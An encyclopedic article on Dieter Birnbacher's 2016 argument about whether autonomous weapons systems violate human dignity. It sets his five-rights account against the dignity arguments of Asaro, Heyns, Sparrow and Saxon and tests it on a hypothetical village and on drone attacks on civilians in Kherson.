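# Dieter Birnbacher on whether autonomous weapons threaten human dignity

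## The case that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, 2012–2016

Dieter Birnbacher, professor of philosophy at the University of Düsseldorf, published the chapter *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* in 2016. He answered that most appeals to dignity against these weapons stretch the concept too far. According to Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, he saw the serious threat in what the weapons do to people, above all to civilians who must live in dread of them. He was responding to an argument that had been developed over the previous four years by philosophers, human rights lawyers and campaigners who wanted states to ban the weapons.

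### The weapons and the laws of war

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense has used nearly the same words since 2012, and Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, did so too in a 2013 report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in part. The American Predator and Reaper drones of those years do not meet this definition, because a distant human operator still chose the target and fired. Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, noted that an AWS need not be a single machine. A computer in one country could take images from a surveillance drone in another and direct a missile somewhere else.

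Mines also go off without a further human decision, and few people think of them as robots. Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, therefore added the condition that the system must be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom or what it will attack. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch defined the weapons by the absence of "meaningful human control", which requires a person to make or effectively supervise decisions to use force.

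International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and never to target civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, so an attacker may sometimes knowingly cause civilian deaths. IHL also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Applying these rules requires a good deal of context. Sparrow notes that men in some regions carry rifles as a matter of honour, and that a computer could hardly tell whether a soldier cut off from his comrades is unconscious or lying in ambush.

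### Why a ban needed more than IHL

The early case against AWS relied on these rules. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which argued, in Sharkey's summary, that machines cannot apply distinction and proportionality because both require human judgement. The report also warned that robots would lack compassion and that nobody could answer for their mistakes. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, launched in April 2013.

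An objection of this kind depends on what engineers can build. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, had already accepted in 2011 that someone might program a robot to behave "more ethically and far more cautiously" than a human being, though he doubted that anyone could do it reliably. The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further, arguing that robots feel neither fear nor anger and that designers can make them take greater risks to be sure of a target. Sparrow rejected much of Arkin's case but conceded that, against submarines, aircraft or tanks in areas with few civilians, AWS might distinguish lawful targets more reliably than people do.

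An opponent who relied only on distinction would have to concede in those settings. Rosert and Sauer later added in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the argument from distinction seems to permit machines to kill combatants, as long as civilians are not harmed.

The dignity argument avoids both problems. It holds that killing by AWS violates human dignity even if the weapon obeys IHL, and even if it does so better than soldiers. Asaro and Heyns both said explicitly that AWS would remain unacceptable in that case. The argument appealed to supporters of a ban because no improvement in sensors or software could refute it. But its defenders then have the difficult task of explaining what wrong remains, and who suffers it, if the machine attacks only lawful targets and kills fewer bystanders than a platoon would.

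### Duties of the attacker

One way to meet that burden is to look at the person who should have decided. A 2018 report for the Böll Foundation, which Sharkey summarises, separates claims about the duties of those who kill from claims about the rights of those who are killed. Writers between 2012 and 2016 often conflated the two, although they have to be justified on different grounds.

Asaro's 2012 article is mainly about duty. He is a philosopher of technology and a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had called in 2009 for talks on prohibiting armed autonomous machines. His central claim is that neither individuals nor states may delegate to a machine the power to start using lethal force, unless a human being has determined "in each and every case" that the force is morally and legally legitimate. He derived this duty from existing law. He argued that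 the rules of IHL, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation. For example, under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian becomes a legitimate target by joining the fighting only if the person's act crosses a threshold of harm, directly causes that harm, and is designed to help one side and hurt the other. Applying this test requires someone to consider the evidence, deliberate over rival readings of it and reach an informed opinion. The human rights to life and to due process yield only under limited conditions, and a killing without this deliberation has not met those conditions, whoever the victim is.

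Asaro wanted a treaty to state the duty explicitly. He thought it would bind police forces, border guards and prisons as well as armies. His argument relies little on dignity. The term appears near the end of the article, in a list with morality, justice and law of what a ban would preserve.

Heyns made a claim about the attacker's side that relies more on dignity. He held that the people in whose name a state uses AWS lose dignity too, because they give up the opportunity to make a moral decision and so to be moral persons. His 2016 chapter, *Autonomous weapons systems*, explains how this happens. Remote-controlled drones had allowed humans to be physically absent from the battlefield. With AWS they would also be "psychologically absent", since a computer would decide when to use force and against whom.

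### Rights of the target

In *Shaking the Foundations*, its 2014 report on the human rights implications of autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch argued that letting a machine determine when to take a life would degrade the dignity of the person it kills. It reasoned that every human being is worthy of respect, and that an inanimate machine can neither respect the value of a life nor understand what its loss means. Writing for the same organisation in *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons*, Stephen Goose said that states would cross a fundamental moral line by ceding such decisions to machines.

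A rifle bullet cannot grasp the value of a life either, so the argument also needs the premise that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, makes the decision to kill. Much depends on whether that description is right.

Heyns's version concerns the victim's situation. In a 2017 article, the fullest statement of his view, he wrote that an AWS turns the person it targets into "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance of appealing to the humanity of the enemy. His earlier writings gave the point a more Kantian basis, drawing on Kant's view that persons have a worth that forbids others to treat them as mere things. In the 2017 article he drew instead on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which ties the right to life closely to the right to dignity. He also applied the idea outside war. Pop notes in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that Heyns's strongest phrase,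 that such force is an "affront to human dignity", referred to unmanned systems in law enforcement.

People attacked by an autonomous weapon cannot plead with it, as they might with a soldier at close range, but the victims of artillery or a high-altitude bomber cannot plead with anyone either. If this were all that was wrong with autonomous weapons, much of modern warfare would be wrong in the same way.

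Asaro also moved towards arguing from the target's perspective. In a talk in Florence in April 2014, reported in Dan Saxon's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), he argued that death is irrevocable and that people who die by force deserve a valid reason for it. He held that an algorithm's calculation cannot provide the respect that a human review would. He added that algorithms are "locked in" because, unlike people, they cannot develop new moral values.

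### Sparrow on respect for the enemy

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, asked what could be wrong with an AWS that reliably picks out lawful targets. He started from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that the rules of war rest on respect for persons. According to Nagel, whatever one person intentionally does to another, even an enemy, must address the other as a subject. Killing can meet this requirement, because a soldier who asks whether the figure in front of him is a civilian acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argued that this relationship between persons is missing when a robot selects the target, since in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

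Sparrow acknowledged that the argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the commanding officer kills with it, without knowing who will die. The same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, or a soldier who lays a mine. If they can stand in a relationship of respect to their enemies, so can the officer who launches an AWS. Sparrow thought the comparison might make people less comfortable with mines. He also noted that admirers of AWS cannot easily praise a machine for its complex decisions and then call it a mere tool. Still, he accepted that some of the weapons then being designed would have no agency.

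For those weapons, Sparrow argued from what an attack expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him as a human being. Whether an act shows contempt depends partly on shared social understandings. Sparrow cited a public opinion survey that found strong hostility to the idea of robots killing people, and he took this to mean that most people already see such killing as treating human beings "like vermin".

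He admitted that a case resting on convention is much weaker than critics of AWS might prefer, but he judged it strong enough to support a treaty. Chemical weapons, after all, were once considered a legitimate means of war. One doubt is that respondents who dislike killer robots may fear malfunction rather than disrespect, and the survey result alone is not enough to tell which. Another is that if the wrong depends on what people currently understand by respect, a generation used to such weapons might no longer see their use as wrong.

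The argument fits both sides of the Böll Foundation's division because the attacker owes the target a duty of respect. It also protects enemy soldiers, whom most objections to autonomous weapons don't address.

### Saxon's objections

Saxon, a lecturer in humanitarian law at Leiden University College, examined Asaro's Florence talk in his 2016 doctoral thesis. He granted that people in war sometimes show a mercy that machines would lack. At Fredericksburg in 1862, for example, Confederate troops declined to counter-attack a beaten Union army, and one of their officers later explained that they did not want more bloodshed. But Saxon denied that a lawful killing by an autonomous weapon violates the dignity of the person killed.

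His simplest point is that IHL has never required anyone to give the victim a reason. Combatants may kill enemy combatants without explanation, and civilians killed in a proportionate attack are unlikely to learn the reasoning behind it. This counts against a right to receive a reason, but it does little to weaken Asaro's 2012 argument, which requires only that the killing be considered beforehand, whether or not the victim hears about it. The proportionality rule itself requires an attacker to weigh reasons before striking.

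Saxon also argued that Asaro partly confuses losing one's life with losing one's dignity. In the Kvočka case of 2001, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder in itself does not amount to the crime of outrages upon personal dignity, which concerns humiliation and degradation. The European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights also examine the right to life separately from the ban on degrading treatment. Saxon concluded that dignity depends on how and why others treat us, not on whether a human or a machine does so.

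These rulings are good evidence that the law does not count every killing as an offence against dignity. They are weaker evidence against Asaro and Heyns's claim that a particular manner of killing could be one, and no court had yet considered that question for AWS. Some of the material in Saxon's own footnotes supports the other side. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that human life is the vital basis of human dignity, so in Germany a state that violates the right to life also offends against dignity. The International Criminal Court's definition of outrages upon dignity covers the dead, and its judges have counted burying corpses in latrine pits as an example. The law can therefore recognise an insult that the person does not feel, which is close to what Sparrow needed for his argument.

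Saxon answered the complaint that algorithms preclude moral growth by arguing that the nature of many human beings precludes it too, drawing on Primo Levi and Hannah Arendt for evidence. He rejected the claim about the target's dignity but kept a version of the claim about the attacker's. He held that autonomous warfare would move too fast for human reflection, and that handing over decisions about important values violates the dignity of the living, especially those responsible for conducting hostilities.

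### Florence and the 2016 volume

Birnbacher's chapter came out of a workshop that the European University Institute held in Florence on 24 and 25 April 2014, where Asaro also spoke. Dignity was on the programme. It had not been on the list of topics for the Institute's smaller workshop on law and policy for autonomous military systems in March 2013, which covered terminology, legal rules, accountability and the role of civilians. Within weeks of the Florence workshop, Heyns and Asaro argued that autonomous weapons violate human dignity before government delegates in Geneva, at the first UN expert meeting on the weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will (2014), a disarmament monitoring group.

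In 2016 Bhuta, Beck and colleagues published the workshop's book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy*, with work by lawyers, philosophers, roboticists and sociologists. It has the same subtitle as the conference, but the acknowledgements do not list the speakers, and it is unconfirmed whether Birnbacher gave a talk in Florence. Heyns wrote the opening chapter, and Saxon wrote one on American policy. The part on human dignity has two chapters. Birnbacher wrote the first, and in the second the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini moves from arguments about duty to the weapons' wider consequences for peace. The editors side with the dignity argument in their concluding chapter. By Sharkey's account, they argue that letting machines make life-or-death decisions would compromise the value of each individual as a subject of law.

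## What Birnbacher counts as a violation of human dignity

For about two decades before he turned to weapons, Birnbacher wrote about the misuse of the word "dignity", mostly in German debates about embryos, cloning and surrogate motherhood. Much of the account in his 2016 chapter comes from that work, including the complaint that people use the word in an "inflationary" way.

### Dignity in German bioethics

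Germany's constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, so the charge that a practice violates it has legal as well as moral force. Opponents of germ-line gene therapy, surrogacy and embryo research often made that charge. In *Ambiguities in the Concept of Menschenwürde* (1996), Birnbacher called this use of the concept of human dignity (*Menschenwürde*) irritating and clearly inflationary. He wrote that its ambiguities invite the suspicion that it is a *Leerformel*, an empty formula that people can fill to suit themselves.

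Birnbacher examined the suspicion at length in *Instrumentalisierung und Menschenwürde*, an essay on embryo and stem cell research from the early 2000s. He observed that people readily agree that dignity is enormously important but find it harder to agree on what it refers to, and he compared this with talk about God. The word "dignity" often works as a "conversation stopper" because it can make asking for reasons seem almost indecent, which suits people who have a strong intuition but no good argument. Its meaning had also changed. Kant's typical examples of violations were slavery and the trade in human beings, which take away a person's self-determination. In bioethics, people increasingly used the term to protect the natural way human life begins, even against couples who had freely chosen assisted reproduction.

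Birnbacher thought the concept of human dignity could have vague edges as long as it kept a core of meaning, and he distinguished three related concepts. In the strong sense, every living human being has dignity from birth and holds moral rights because of it. In a weaker sense, embryos and corpses also have dignity and are owed a more limited respect. People also speak of the dignity of the species, for example when they object to human–animal hybrids or reproductive cloning. Birnbacher gave this third kind little weight. He argued that cloning does not in itself violate any right of the person it produces, and that people who object to it on these grounds are really objecting to the crossing of a natural boundary.

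### Instrumentalization and weighing

Many appeals to dignity, including some against autonomous weapons, are objections to treating a person as a tool. Birnbacher used "instrumentalization" neutrally, to mean any use of a person to serve other people's ends. Employers use workers this way, and states use police officers and soldiers this way, usually without violating their dignity. Kant himself forbade only the use of people *merely* as means.

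According to Birnbacher, using someone without their consent normally violates their dignity only if it harms them considerably, or if it also takes away their freedom or destroys their self-respect. German drug law, for example, permits harmless medical trials on small children, who cannot consent themselves, and most countries let doctors take bone marrow from a child to save a sibling.

He also distinguished using from destroying. He thought abortion generally raised questions about protecting life rather than dignity, because it destroys an embryo without exploiting it for someone else's purposes. Research that consumes embryos does exploit them, but since embryos have dignity only in the weaker sense, he held that sufficiently important aims could outweigh that dignity.

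Only another right of the same kind can outweigh a right that comes with dignity in the strong sense, as when doctors restrict a confused patient's freedom to keep the patient fed. Most moral rights are easier to outweigh. A debtor, for instance, may use the money to save a stranger from disaster before repaying the lender.

Birnbacher saw that such a strong claim is plausible only if dignity covers very little. He therefore limited each right to a minimum and left out any general right to life. If dignity included such a right, that right would have to be absolute. He thought only pacifists would accept this, since every legal system permits killing in self-defence and in defensive war.

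His 2004 essay *Menschenwürde – abwägbar oder unabwägbar?* ("Human dignity: can it be weighed or not?") makes the same argument, according to a summary for teachers in ZPG Ethik's *Kompetenzorientiert Unterrichten im Fach Ethik* (2012). It holds that the strong rights cannot be weighed but the duties towards embryos and corpses can, and it does not derive a general right to life from either.

On Birnbacher's view, killing in war does not violate dignity simply because it is killing. Anyone who argues that autonomous weapons violate dignity therefore has to point to something else, perhaps how they kill or how the threat of being killed affects people.

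### An open concept and the wish for an absolute

Birnbacher begins his 2016 chapter by describing human dignity as one of the most important "integrative formulas" in international politics. He calls it an "essentially open concept". Like justice or peace, it leaves room for different interpretations, so states with opposed ideologies have been able to agree on it since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948.

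People in politics also want an absolute principle that stands above all others and beyond controversy. Birnbacher thinks dignity suits this role because its content is open and it does not depend on any particular metaphysics, so a believer and an atheist can both sign a treaty that invokes it.

If a principle is beyond dispute but open to reinterpretation, anyone can try to use it to put their own opinion beyond dispute. Birnbacher limits this risk by tying dignity closely to basic rights. The list of those rights can change, and his earlier essay describes how it grew. Freedom of action and decision is among the oldest. The right to help in need came from the social movements of the nineteenth century and is missing in Kant. The right to relief from suffering is more recent still and was partly influenced by the idea of a dignified death. In the 2016 chapter, Birnbacher writes that extensions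 usually respond to new threats, including new technology, and that they build on the established content.

Opponents of AWS could use this to argue that machines that select people to kill are the sort of new threat Birnbacher has in mind, and that the list should now include a right not to be killed on a machine's decision. His account does not rule out such a right in advance, but opponents of AWS would have to show how it continues the rights already on the list.

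### The five rights

By human dignity Birnbacher means the inherent worth of every human being. According to Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, the German word conveys this meaning more readily than the English one, which also covers a person's rank or bearing. Birnbacher holds that this worth implies a set of basic rights, and he offers a "tentative" list, which Sharkey reports in full. Every person has a right:

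1. not to suffer severe humiliation or become an object of public contempt;
2. to a minimum of freedom to act and decide;
3. to support in situations of severe need;
4. to a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering;
5. not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends, that is, without consent and with severe harm or a risk of it.

Birnbacher adds that privacy should also count as a right. His list differs slightly from his earlier one, which guaranteed help only to people who were not to blame for their need. The fifth right now mentions the risk of harm, which is relevant to weapons because they endanger many more people than they hit.

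Dignity protects only a minimum of each good. A curfew restricts freedom and may be unjust, but it need not violate human dignity. Taking away all of a person's freedom of action does violate it. In his earlier essay, Birnbacher applies this even to someone who has taken all freedom from others.

Other philosophers would include more. Sharkey compares Birnbacher's list with that of Martha Nussbaum, who holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires a threshold level of ten capabilities, including living to a normal age, moving freely and having an emotional life not blighted by fear. Sharkey finds that AWS would damage at least four of the ten. Because Nussbaum's list includes life itself and Birnbacher's does not, the two can agree on all the facts about a weapon and still disagree about whether it threatens human dignity.

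### Three inflationary uses

Birnbacher objects to three ways of stretching the concept of human dignity. One is to apply it to the human species. Sharkey's example is the claim that delegating the decision to kill to machines is against human dignity, which Birnbacher reads as a claim about humanity as a whole. Similarly, Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn write, in a sentence the ICRC quotes on its blog, that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill a human "is to abandon the concept of human dignity". But abandoning a concept does not in itself wrong any particular person. Johnson and Axinn go on to say that such a machine treats a rational being as a mere object, which is a complaint on behalf of an individual.

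People also inflate the concept when they equate dignity with the whole of morality, so that every immoral act becomes an offence against it. Some critics hold that AWS violate dignity because they cannot comply with IHL. A weapon that cannot tell a farmer from a fighter is unacceptable, but its failure to comply with IHL is enough to explain why. Zając credits Birnbacher with the point that a separate argument from dignity becomes relevant only after one has settled whether a weapon complies with IHL. Birnbacher also worries that if every wrong counts as a violation of dignity, the concept will no longer distinguish the gravest wrongs from the rest.

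In its remaining use, the term "human dignity" expresses revulsion or closes a discussion. Birnbacher writes, in a passage Zając quotes, that calling an act contrary to dignity seems to justify the judgement that it is immoral, "whereas it only reaffirms it". Sharkey gives an example that is not in Birnbacher's chapter. When scientists called for a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over its weapons research, its president replied that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey points out that this doesn't tell us what else the university would refuse to do. It might have been giving up all military research, or only research on weapons that break IHL.

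She also recognizes that such language is useful in a campaign, because it evokes a visceral response and can serve as a rallying cry. Birnbacher need not deny this. The revulsion may even be justified, but then its defenders should state what justifies it, because that is the argument.

### The person, the right and the violation

Zając turns these objections into a test of whether an argument from dignity identifies a specific wrong that an AWS does to a specific person and explains how that wrong comes about. Since Birnbacher ties dignity to basic rights, a complete argument names the person and the right, and explains how the weapon violates that right.

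The test has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version requires only that critics explain the violation in enough detail and show that the harm is serious enough to count, given what war already permits. In the stronger version, a violation of dignity always consists in some other serious wrong, so it makes no sense to say "none of my rights were violated but my human dignity was". Zając thinks Birnbacher holds the stronger view. Zając himself thinks the lack of an identifiable rights violation substantially weakens an argument but does not automatically refute it.

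According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that is shared by all AWS, unique to them, and always inconsistent with dignity. Even the stronger version of Birnbacher's test does not require such a property. If an AWS violates someone's right, it does so even if a piloted bomber would have violated the same right.

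### The individual target

Sharkey calls the complaint about the species "a little contentious". She notes that references to collective dignity are increasing, although the philosopher Micha Werner, whose review she cites, doubts that the idea is useful. He accepts that a group can have dignity in the sense of having rights or duties, but finds it unclear whether these belong to the group or its members.

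Her other reply, which she credits to an anonymous reviewer, is more damaging. Each decision to leave a killing to a machine might violate the dignity of the individual targeted, in which case the argument need not appeal to the dignity of the species. Heyns and Human Rights Watch had mostly made the argument this way. Birnbacher's first complaint therefore defeats some loose formulations of the dignity argument, but not the argument itself.

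A critic who replies this way still has to say which right the machine violates. The right against humiliation fits better than the fifth right, which seems closest, because it does not depend on using people. An army that shoots an enemy soldier usually wants him out of the way, and by Birnbacher's own distinction that is destroying him, not using him. The critic would then have to explain why being killed by an algorithm humiliates someone more than being killed by a mortar shell. Sparrow attempted roughly this with his argument about the social meaning of an attack.

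Appealing to the dignity of the human species would not help the case against AWS much. In an earlier essay, Birnbacher recognised such a dignity, but only as a source of weak duties, far less binding than the rights of living people. If AWS violated it but killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the lives saved would surely matter more.

### Whether the test is circular

Other philosophers would reject Birnbacher's requirement that a violation of dignity involve a right someone can point to. In *Menschenwürde*, Bielefeldt (2008) lists Birnbacher among the critics who suspect that appeals to dignity are irrational, and replies that contracts, promises and laws can bind people only because people respect one another as beings capable of responsibility. Dignity stands for this respect, so he considers it the basis of all rights rather than one right among others. On this view, Birnbacher has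 the order wrong, because dignity explains why people have rights. He would also be assuming the point in dispute, that dignity has no content beyond those rights.

Birnbacher's own description of dignity as a "heuristic tool" for extending the list of basic rights supports this objection. If people can discover a new right by thinking about dignity, they must sometimes be able to recognise an affront to dignity before the right is on the list. That is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the test.

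Birnbacher answers this in the earlier essay, where he justifies the rights by the basic human needs they protect, such as subsistence, security, freedom and self-respect. He holds that dignity belongs to everyday morality and law, and that ethical theory can do without it, much as people calculate with natural numbers without knowing how mathematicians define them. A new threat to one of these needs would then warrant a new right, without any appeal to dignity. This removes the circularity, but only for readers who accept an ethics based on needs, which a Kantian would not.

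Bielefeldt cannot prove his starting point either. He concedes that every attempt to justify dignity directly ends in a tautology or breaks off, and that appealing to dignity does not by itself give precise guidance on hard questions in biotechnology. The weaker version of the test can therefore apply, since someone who thinks dignity is the basis of all rights still has to explain how a particular weapon affects it.

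Den Hartogh takes a middle position in *Is human dignity the ground of human rights?*. He denies that dignity grounds rights, because we determine whether a being has rights by looking at its interests and capacities, and asking whether it also has dignity tells us nothing more. That favours Birnbacher over Bielefeldt. But den Hartogh also thinks that appeals to dignity serve a separate purpose. He argues that rights protect people against harm and interference, while dignity protects them against offence, which is often defined by convention. An act could then insult a person's dignity without violating any other right, contrary to the stronger version of the test. He adds that people tend to overrate such symbolic wrongs, and that an appeal to dignity need not be decisive when it conflicts with someone's welfare or autonomy.

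Neither view has prevailed in law. Sandkühler, in *Menschliche Würde*, quotes the official explanations of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which describe dignity both as a fundamental right in itself and as the foundation of the others. Heyns, too, wrote of a right to dignity. If there is such a right, a critic of AWS can satisfy that part of the test by naming it, but must still explain how being killed by a machine violates it when being killed lawfully by a soldier does not.

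## Birnbacher's verdict in 2016: whose dignity is at risk, and from what

In the second half of his chapter Birnbacher applies this account to AWS, asking whose dignity they could violate, and how.

### Soldiers as "part of the game"

Birnbacher excludes soldiers at the outset because, in words Zając quotes, "Soldiers are part of the game", active players and therefore passive ones too. In Sharkey's summary, soldiers already know what war involves and may have had a chance to opt out, while civilians usually cannot escape the danger. Birnbacher is concerned both with AWS attacks on civilians and with attacks on military targets that kill civilians incidentally.

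Zając builds on much of the chapter but thinks this step severely limits it. He takes Birnbacher to mean that because an enemy may blamelessly kill combatants in war, no killing in war can wrong them. He argues that this is false even on the American political theorist Michael Walzer's theory of war, which he thinks Birnbacher is following. IHL forbids killing soldiers by treachery or in ways that cause needless suffering, and Zając adds the rare case in which a soldier's death would plainly serve no military goal. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British non-profit organisation Article 36, lists further limits. No force may fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, and attackers must do everything feasible to check that the law does not protect their target. An AWS that could not recognise a surrender would in effect leave no survivors, whatever its commander intended.

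Zając's reading is harsh for so short a remark. Birnbacher might have meant only that soldiers have accepted the risk of a lawful death. But the exclusion is also a problem because Heyns told diplomats in Geneva in 2014 that, where force is used, the right to dignity mainly protects the people targeted, not incidental casualties. Birnbacher therefore discusses civilians in response to a claim that is largely about soldiers.

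Excluding soldiers also fits badly with his own definition of dignity. If dignity is the worth of every human being, nobody loses it by becoming a soldier, so the argument has to rest on consent. That works for volunteers, but much less well for conscripts, and hardly at all for two groups Zając mentions, child soldiers and men who fight because their families are threatened.

Birnbacher's test could easily be extended to soldiers. A soldier has the same five rights as any other person, and by joining an army gives up some protection against being killed but none against severe humiliation. Zając says in a footnote that the extended test would cover treacherous attacks, needless suffering and prohibited weapons such as glass projectiles. He doubts that AWS are especially prone to any of these, and thinks they would be less capable of treachery than people. The extension would therefore protect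 soldiers from cruel or unlawful attacks, but not from being killed quickly and lawfully by a machine, which is what Heyns and Sparrow objected to.

If months of dread can violate a farmer's dignity, it is hard to see why they could not violate a conscript's. But admitting this would make much of ordinary trench warfare a violation of dignity, and Birnbacher had left a general right to life off his list to avoid a conclusion only pacifists would accept. Avoiding such a conclusion gives him a better reason for leaving soldiers out than the comparison with a game, though this reason concerns the theory's implications rather than what soldiers suffer.

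### Dread

According to Sharkey, Birnbacher thinks the use of AWS demeans or humiliates civilians only by causing them mental pain and suffering, not in itself. He thus rejects Heyns's familiar claim that "giving machines greater power to take life and death decisions is demeaning". He does accept that the weapons can deprive civilians of even a minimal quality of life, and that deploying them against civilians treats them as means to an end that ignores their own aims and interests.

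Sharkey reports several features of autonomous weapons that Birnbacher thinks likely to cause severe dread. Usually only one side has the weapons, so the other side's population bears the danger alone. The weapons are unpredictable, so a villager cannot tell when one will strike or whom. They are also inscrutable, so after an attack the survivors cannot work out what the victim did that they should avoid doing. And the weapons are poor at telling civilians from combatants and at observing proportionality, so being a civilian offers little safety. The resulting pain could be intense enough to violate the dignity of potential victims as well as actual ones, as torture does.

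Ozlem Ulgen, a lawyer whose 2016 paper Sharkey summarises, reaches a similar conclusion from Kantian premises. She argues that the continued threat of AWS can cause civilians unacceptable psychological harm, and that one-sided use denies the equality of persons because it takes the attackers out of danger while increasing the danger to their targets. A critic of AWS can therefore accept the point about dread without accepting Birnbacher's list of rights.

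The comparison with torture is weaker than it looks, because a torturer intends the victim's pain and uses it, whereas an army may regard the fear of nearby villagers as a regrettable side effect. On Birnbacher's account of instrumentalization, an army that frightens civilians to break their will is using them, so the fifth right applies. If the fear is incidental, the army is not using them, and the complaint has to rest on the right to a minimum quality of life.

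Dread also depends on what people believe. An AWS might hardly ever hit a civilian and still terrify the people living under it because they had heard otherwise. Since Birnbacher holds that the violation consists in subjective suffering, he seems committed to saying that this weapon could violate their dignity too, at least until they learned to trust it.

Sharkey notes that remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause the same pain, fear and anxiety, depending on how armies use them, and she attributes this view to Birnbacher. Autonomy is therefore not what makes the harm a violation of dignity. It could still make the harm more likely, because Birnbacher expects people to dread, among other things, not knowing whom the weapon will attack, an uncertainty that Sparrow included in his definition.

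### One village and three weapons

Suppose a few hundred villagers live beside a road that one army uses to bring up supplies. The opposing army attacks the road for six months with AWS that circle overhead and choose their own targets, then for six months with drones that pilots steer by camera, and then for six months with artillery. In each period the attacks comply with IHL and incidentally kill five villagers.

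The right to a minimum quality of life is most obviously at stake. Under the AWS, people hear engines all day and do not know what sets off an attack, so they stop going out. Under the piloted drones, they hear the same engines and probably behave the same way, although a pilot might recognise a funeral procession and hold fire. Shelling is more violent while it lasts, but if it comes at certain hours and falls near the road, the villagers can plan around it. If it continues day and night, artillery may be the worst of the three. Shell fragments can also kill people slowly. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* raises the possibility that precise weapons which kill at once might be an improvement, so the AWS could be better in this respect.

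Being unable to reach the fields or a neighbour's house for half a year might violate the right to a minimum of freedom, but having to avoid the road at noon would not. The right to support in severe need is threatened when an ambulance crew is too afraid to drive to the village, whether they fear an autonomous weapon that may not recognise the ambulance, a pilot who may not care, or an unguided shell.

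None of the three weapons humiliates the villagers simply by being there. The army is also not using the villagers as means as long as it is aiming at the road. With any of the weapons, it would be using them as means if its commanders attacked in order to empty the village.

On Birnbacher's list, whether the AWS threatens the villagers' dignity more than the piloted drone depends on how long the attacks last, how much of ordinary life they shut down and what they are for. The AWS would be a greater threat if nobody could tell what it would attack, but a smaller one if it reliably attacked only military lorries and the villagers knew this, because they could then walk to the fields with less fear than under a pilot whose moods they could not guess.

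### Civilians under drones, 2024–2026

When Birnbacher wrote, dread of this kind was mostly a prediction. The evidence is now much better, though most of it concerns remotely piloted drones. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people from in and around the city of Kherson and established the location of 124 videos of attacks for *They are hunting us* (2025), its report to the UN Human Rights Council. It found that from July 2024 Russian drone operators had systematically attacked civilians along more than 100 kilometres of the opposite bank of the Dnipro River. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 dead and 1,405 injured by 10 March 2025.

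Residents described constant fear. They stayed indoors as much as they could, went out on cloudy days and hid under trees. Buses and taxis stopped serving dangerous districts, and repair crews could not restore electricity, gas or water to many areas. One woman's husband bled to death because the danger from drones delayed the ambulance. Thousands left, and many of those who stayed were older people with nowhere to go.

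All five of Birnbacher's rights are at stake here. People lost most of their freedom of movement, help in emergencies and a tolerable daily life. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units published footage of the attacks, edited to look like video games, and the Commission found that publishing videos of civilians being killed and injured was itself the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity. That crime closely matches a violation of the right not to become an object of public contempt. The Commission also concluded that the attackers' primary purpose was to spread terror, and that the campaign appeared designed to force the population to leave, which is using people as means in Birnbacher's sense.

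A remote pilot watched through the drone's camera in real time, chose the target and released the explosive, so the drones were not autonomous. This strongly supports Birnbacher's claim that non-autonomous weapons can do the same harm.

The Kherson drone attacks fit Birnbacher's list of causes less well. The pilots could tell civilians from soldiers very well, and they used that ability to hunt civilians. Their intentions were clear, because the channels announced that any movement inside a marked "red zone" was a target. Both armies used drones extensively, so possession was not one-sided. Life became unbearable because the attackers meant to kill civilians and could follow them down the street. An army could get the same result from AWS just by instructing them to attack whatever moved.

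The Kherson evidence is limited because these attacks were already war crimes, so anyone can condemn them under IHL without mentioning dignity, as Birnbacher would presumably insist. The dignity argument would add more in a case like the imagined village, where each strike is lawful but people still cannot leave their homes. The Commission's findings show how badly constant drone attacks can damage civilian life, but not how much of that damage would have remained if the pilots had been trying to spare civilians.

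Such attacks have since spread. In October 2025 the Commission reported that short-range drones were now threatening civilians across an area of more than 300 kilometres (United Nations, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks*, 2025). In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that drone attacks had "terrorised civilians" in Ukraine and that drone strikes in Sudan had killed more than 1,000 civilians between January and May (Space War, *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*). By September he was responding to reports that fully autonomous drones were killing people in Ukraine (AFPBB News, *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める*, 2026). Those reports concern who or what does the killing, and are not yet evidence that people living under autonomous drones suffer more, or less, than the people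 of Kherson did.

### Weighing the consequences

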